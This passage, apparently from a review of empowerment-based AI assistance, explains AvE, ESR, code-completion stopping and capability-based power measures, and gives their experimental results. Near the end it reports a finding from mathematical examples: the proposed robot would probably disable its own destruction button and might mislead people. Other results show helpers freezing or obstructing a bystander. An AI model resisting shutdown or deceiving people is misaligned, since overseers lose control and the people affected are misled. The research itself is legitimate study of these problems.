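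Here *a* is the person's action or series of actions, *s*′ is the state some steps later, and *H* is entropy. The mutual information *I* measures how much knowing the person's action reduces uncertainty about the later state. The formula takes the maximum over every way the person might choose actions, so it gives the most influence they could have.

Suppose the hallway leads to four rooms. While the boxes block it, the person ends up in the same place whatever they do, so their empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Once they can walk to any of the four rooms, their empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If a robot instead chose a room and carried them there, their empowerment would still be 0 bits, because their actions would not affect where they ended up.

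Opening more routes doesn't always help. In another example from Du and colleagues, a robot controls four doors. One is too small for the person and two lead to the same place, so opening one of those two and the remaining door gives the person as much empowerment as opening all four.

### Estimating influence from random moves

In a small grid, Du and colleagues estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 random sequences of moves and counting the different outcomes. Counting fails when positions are continuous, because no two outcomes are exactly alike, so their method, Assistance via Empowerment (AvE), uses the variance of the final states instead. This is quick to compute, but chance can also spread out the final states. On an icy floor, random steps end in more places even though the person has less control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut assumes noise is similar everywhere.

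They tested the idea with a simulated person trapped by blocks that only the robot could move. These are the results over 100 trials that began with the person in the centre of the grid:

| Helper | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
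| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment, by counting outcomes | 100% | 4.80 |
| Empowerment, by variance | 100% | 6.71 |
| Helper told the true goal | 100% | 1.91 |

Goal inference failed when the robot put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no new evidence, so neither made any progress. An empowering helper would move the block because that gives the person another square to reach. But when goal inference had a short and correct list of possible goals, the person finished in about half as many steps. The comparison also understates what goal inference can do, since a person who stops beside a block gives a clue that a better model could use.

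Du and colleagues tested copilots with people in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The trained copilots could override the player but couldn't see where the flags were. Twenty people played 50 rounds with each of two copilots. Both were rewarded in training for landing in the right place, and one also received a small empowerment bonus, based on ten random simulations from each state. People landed successfully 33% of the time with the copilot trained with the bonus and 17% with the other. The bonus led the copilot to slow and steady the craft, which made it easier to steer. Participants said this copilot made parts of the task easier, but they didn't report feeling significantly more in control once the analysis corrected for the number of survey questions.

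Both copilots also earned a reward for reaching the goal, so the study shows that empowerment can usefully add to that reward, not that it can replace it. When the empowerment bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. One likely reason is that a spacecraft can still go to many places from the air but not after it has landed.

### Influence under the person's actual behaviour

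Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, drop the maximum from the formula. They measure *effective empowerment*, the influence of the actions that the person actually takes:

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t; s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

The state *s*⁺ comes from a random later moment, which is further ahead on average when γ is larger. If the person uses only two of the four rooms, equally often, their choice of room carries 1 bit of information. Clearing the way to the other two rooms adds nothing unless the person starts to use them.

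Their method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), learns this quantity from experience. It trains networks to pick out the state that really followed a given moment from states that followed other moments. One network's input includes the person's action and another's doesn't. The difference between their scores estimates, up to a constant:

$$\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}$$

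If turning left raises the chance of ending up in a particular room from 1/4 to 1, the turn gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about that outcome. The helper is then trained by reinforcement learning, with this number as its reward.

In a grid with two blocks, ESR and AvE did about equally well, though ESR learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks, ESR earned much more reward, while AvE did worse than a helper acting at random. Myers and colleagues also tested ESR in three Overcooked kitchens, with a network trained on people's play in the person's place. The scores are the rewards earned:

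| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In tests without real people, ESR outperformed the random helper by 21% to 40%, so it clearly learned something useful. The table is weaker evidence against inferring goals, because the reward inference method did little or no better than random.

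Following the person's lead also had a drawback in one episode. The helper waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, although filling another pot that was nearly full would probably have produced soup sooner.

### What the theorem guarantees

Myers and colleagues prove a link between effective empowerment and the reward that the person earns. For γ close enough to 1,

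$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

where *J* is the person's average reward over all the things they might want, β is the rationality parameter from inverse planning, and *e* is about 2.72. Empowerment therefore guarantees a minimum average reward, and doubling that minimum takes four times as much empowerment. The theorem assumes that the person chooses actions according to the usual formula with β, and makes two further assumptions:

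- Goals are spread evenly over states, so that no state is likelier to be wanted than another.
- Every state is reachable, at least under some behaviour of the person and the helper.

A home doesn't meet the first assumption, because people want plates on the dinner table far more often than in the bath. Myers and colleagues say that an uneven spread of goals would need a correction. The proof also treats the distant future as independent of where the person started, which is false when an action can't be undone, such as breaking an egg. And it applies only to a long enough horizon. The experiments used a γ of 0.9, which gives an average horizon of about ten steps, and we can't tell from the theorem whether that is long enough.

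Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem gives only a minimum, so a helper could raise empowerment without raising the person's reward.

### Help that needs a specific goal

One helper in NOPA's tests pursued the most common subgoal among random goals, as a stand-in for empowerment. Puig and colleagues concluded from its low speedup that effective help requires goal inference. But the result is weak evidence against ESR, because this helper didn't compute mutual information. Also, if it drew evenly from all 661 goals, about 95% of its samples would have been about filling the dishwasher or the fridge, which account for 630 of them.

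The conclusion may still be right for chores. Someone setting a table for three can usually reach all the plates and mainly needs help carrying them, so a helper has to know which table they go on. A helper that maximizes the person's empowerment has little reason to finish the job, because a set table doesn't give the person more choices than a bare one.

Some goals require giving up choices. Myers and colleagues point out that having a child leaves a family with fewer options for holidays, but that nobody wants a helper to discourage people from having children for that reason.

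### Coding assistants that know when to stop

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to assistants that complete a programmer's code. A programmer typing a predictable line has little influence over the finished program, because almost anyone would type the same thing. So the assistant should write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

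To train it, Ellis and colleagues cut existing programs at random points and used a language model to find the longest continuation of each whose overall probability stayed above a threshold. For example, if the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3, the first three together have a probability of 0.85, and all four have 0.25. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write three pieces and stop.

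An assistant trained this way helped a simulated programmer, played by a language model, solve 17.6% of 554 competition problems. Versions of the same assistant that were untrained or trained on continuations of a fixed length helped solve at most 7.0%. The comparison doesn't include the simulated programmer working alone.

In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred the trained assistant to an untrained one limited to 20 *tokens* (short pieces of text) per suggestion. Participants accepted 8.1% of the trained assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained one's, and they deleted less of the text they accepted from the trained assistant. But the trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person and the untrained one about 333, so participants each accepted roughly 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and 21 from the untrained one. The trained assistant's advantage was that it made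 fewer unwanted suggestions. Its suggestions were also about half as long, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from stopping at the right place and how much from being brief.

This assistant still has to predict what the person will write next, even though it doesn't identify a goal. It is similar to the autocomplete helper in Minecraft, which saved people very little work. The approach works better for code, perhaps because code is often predictable.

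### Influence over things nobody wants

A person can have a lot of influence over things that don't matter to them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes an example with four possible goals and a board of seven switches that affect none of them. A robot can make either the switches or the routes to the goals work, but not both.

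With the switches working, the person has eight options at each of three steps, including doing nothing, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the routes working, the person can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or reach none, which gives 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the switches, which leaves the person unable to reach any goal.

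Effective empowerment avoids this mistake if the person ignores the switches, because it doesn't count unused influence. But it can't distinguish a working lift from one whose two floor buttons are swapped, because the person's choice determines where they end up in both. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a version of this result, in which swapping the outcomes leaves the information measure at 0.9 bits while the person's success rate falls from 90% to zero.

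Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose measuring power by the goals a person could attain:

$$\text{power} = \log_2 \sum_{g} C(g)^{\zeta}$$

*C*(*g*) is the chance that the person would reach goal *g* if they tried, reduced for delay, and ζ is a number above 1 that favours reliable options. With ζ = 2 and no delay, someone who can be sure of reaching either of two goals has 1 bit of power. Someone with a 50% chance of reaching each of four goals has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

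This measure takes people's mistakes into account. Offering more options puts more goals within reach but also makes a wrong choice more likely, so the best menu has a limited length. For a person with β = 2, it has about six options. Heitzig and Potham also calculate that if people give the wrong order 10% of the time, the robot should usually ask for one confirmation before obeying. A robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would have no reason to limit the menu or ask for confirmation, because that measure assumes the person chooses perfectly.

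The proposal has its own risks. Heitzig and Potham find that their robot would usually allow people to pause it but would probably disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed. The robot might also mislead people about each other's behaviour when false beliefs would help them reach their goals. These results come from mathematical examples, not experiments.

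### Harm to bystanders

Giving one person more control can take it away from someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained helpers in small grids with a person to help and a bystander. They checked whether the bystander had less effective empowerment than with a helper that acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 layouts in which this happened:

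| What the helper can do | Helper maximises the person's empowerment | Helper pursues the person's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two objectives is significant only in the last two rows, where helpers that pursued the person's goal harmed the bystander more often. So harm to bystanders is a problem for assistance in general, not just for empowerment. If any drop counts as harm, as Yang and colleagues define it, a helper with no systematic effect on the bystander would score about 50%. Most of the rates near that level are weak evidence of harm, but 96% is very strong evidence.

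In that case, the helper kept freezing the bystander whenever the bystander moved near the person. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so a helper using it had less reason to stop them. But empowerment caused harm in other ways. One helper pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode.

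One remedy is to have the helper maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original helper had harmed the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the person being helped earned significantly less reward. A sum also allows a large gain for one person to outweigh a total loss for another. Heitzig and Potham's formula for groups gives more weight to whoever has the least power, and with strong enough weighting, no gain to one person can make up for leaving another with no choice.

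### Combining empowerment with a belief about the goal

Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference, and Heitzig and Potham describe a way to do it. They would weight each goal in their formula by the helper's belief *b*(*g*):

$$\log_2 \sum_{g} b(g)\, C(g)^{\zeta}$$

Suppose that putting the plates on the kitchen table makes *C* equal to 1 for setting that table, 0.5 for setting the coffee table and 0.9 for gathering snacks, while handing them to the person makes it 0.9 for all three. With ζ = 2 and every goal weighted equally, handing them over scores higher whatever the person does, at 2.43 against 2.06 before taking logarithms. If the goals are instead weighted by the beliefs from the earlier inverse planning example, handing them over scores higher after the person takes a fork (0.81 against 0.64), but putting them on the kitchen table scores higher after the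 person walks to it (0.90 against 0.81).

The helper keeps the person's options open while it is unsure and gives more specific help as the evidence builds. Heitzig and Potham also suggest letting a designer adjust how quickly the helper's belief changes, to control how much it relies on its guesses. They have not yet tested the combination.
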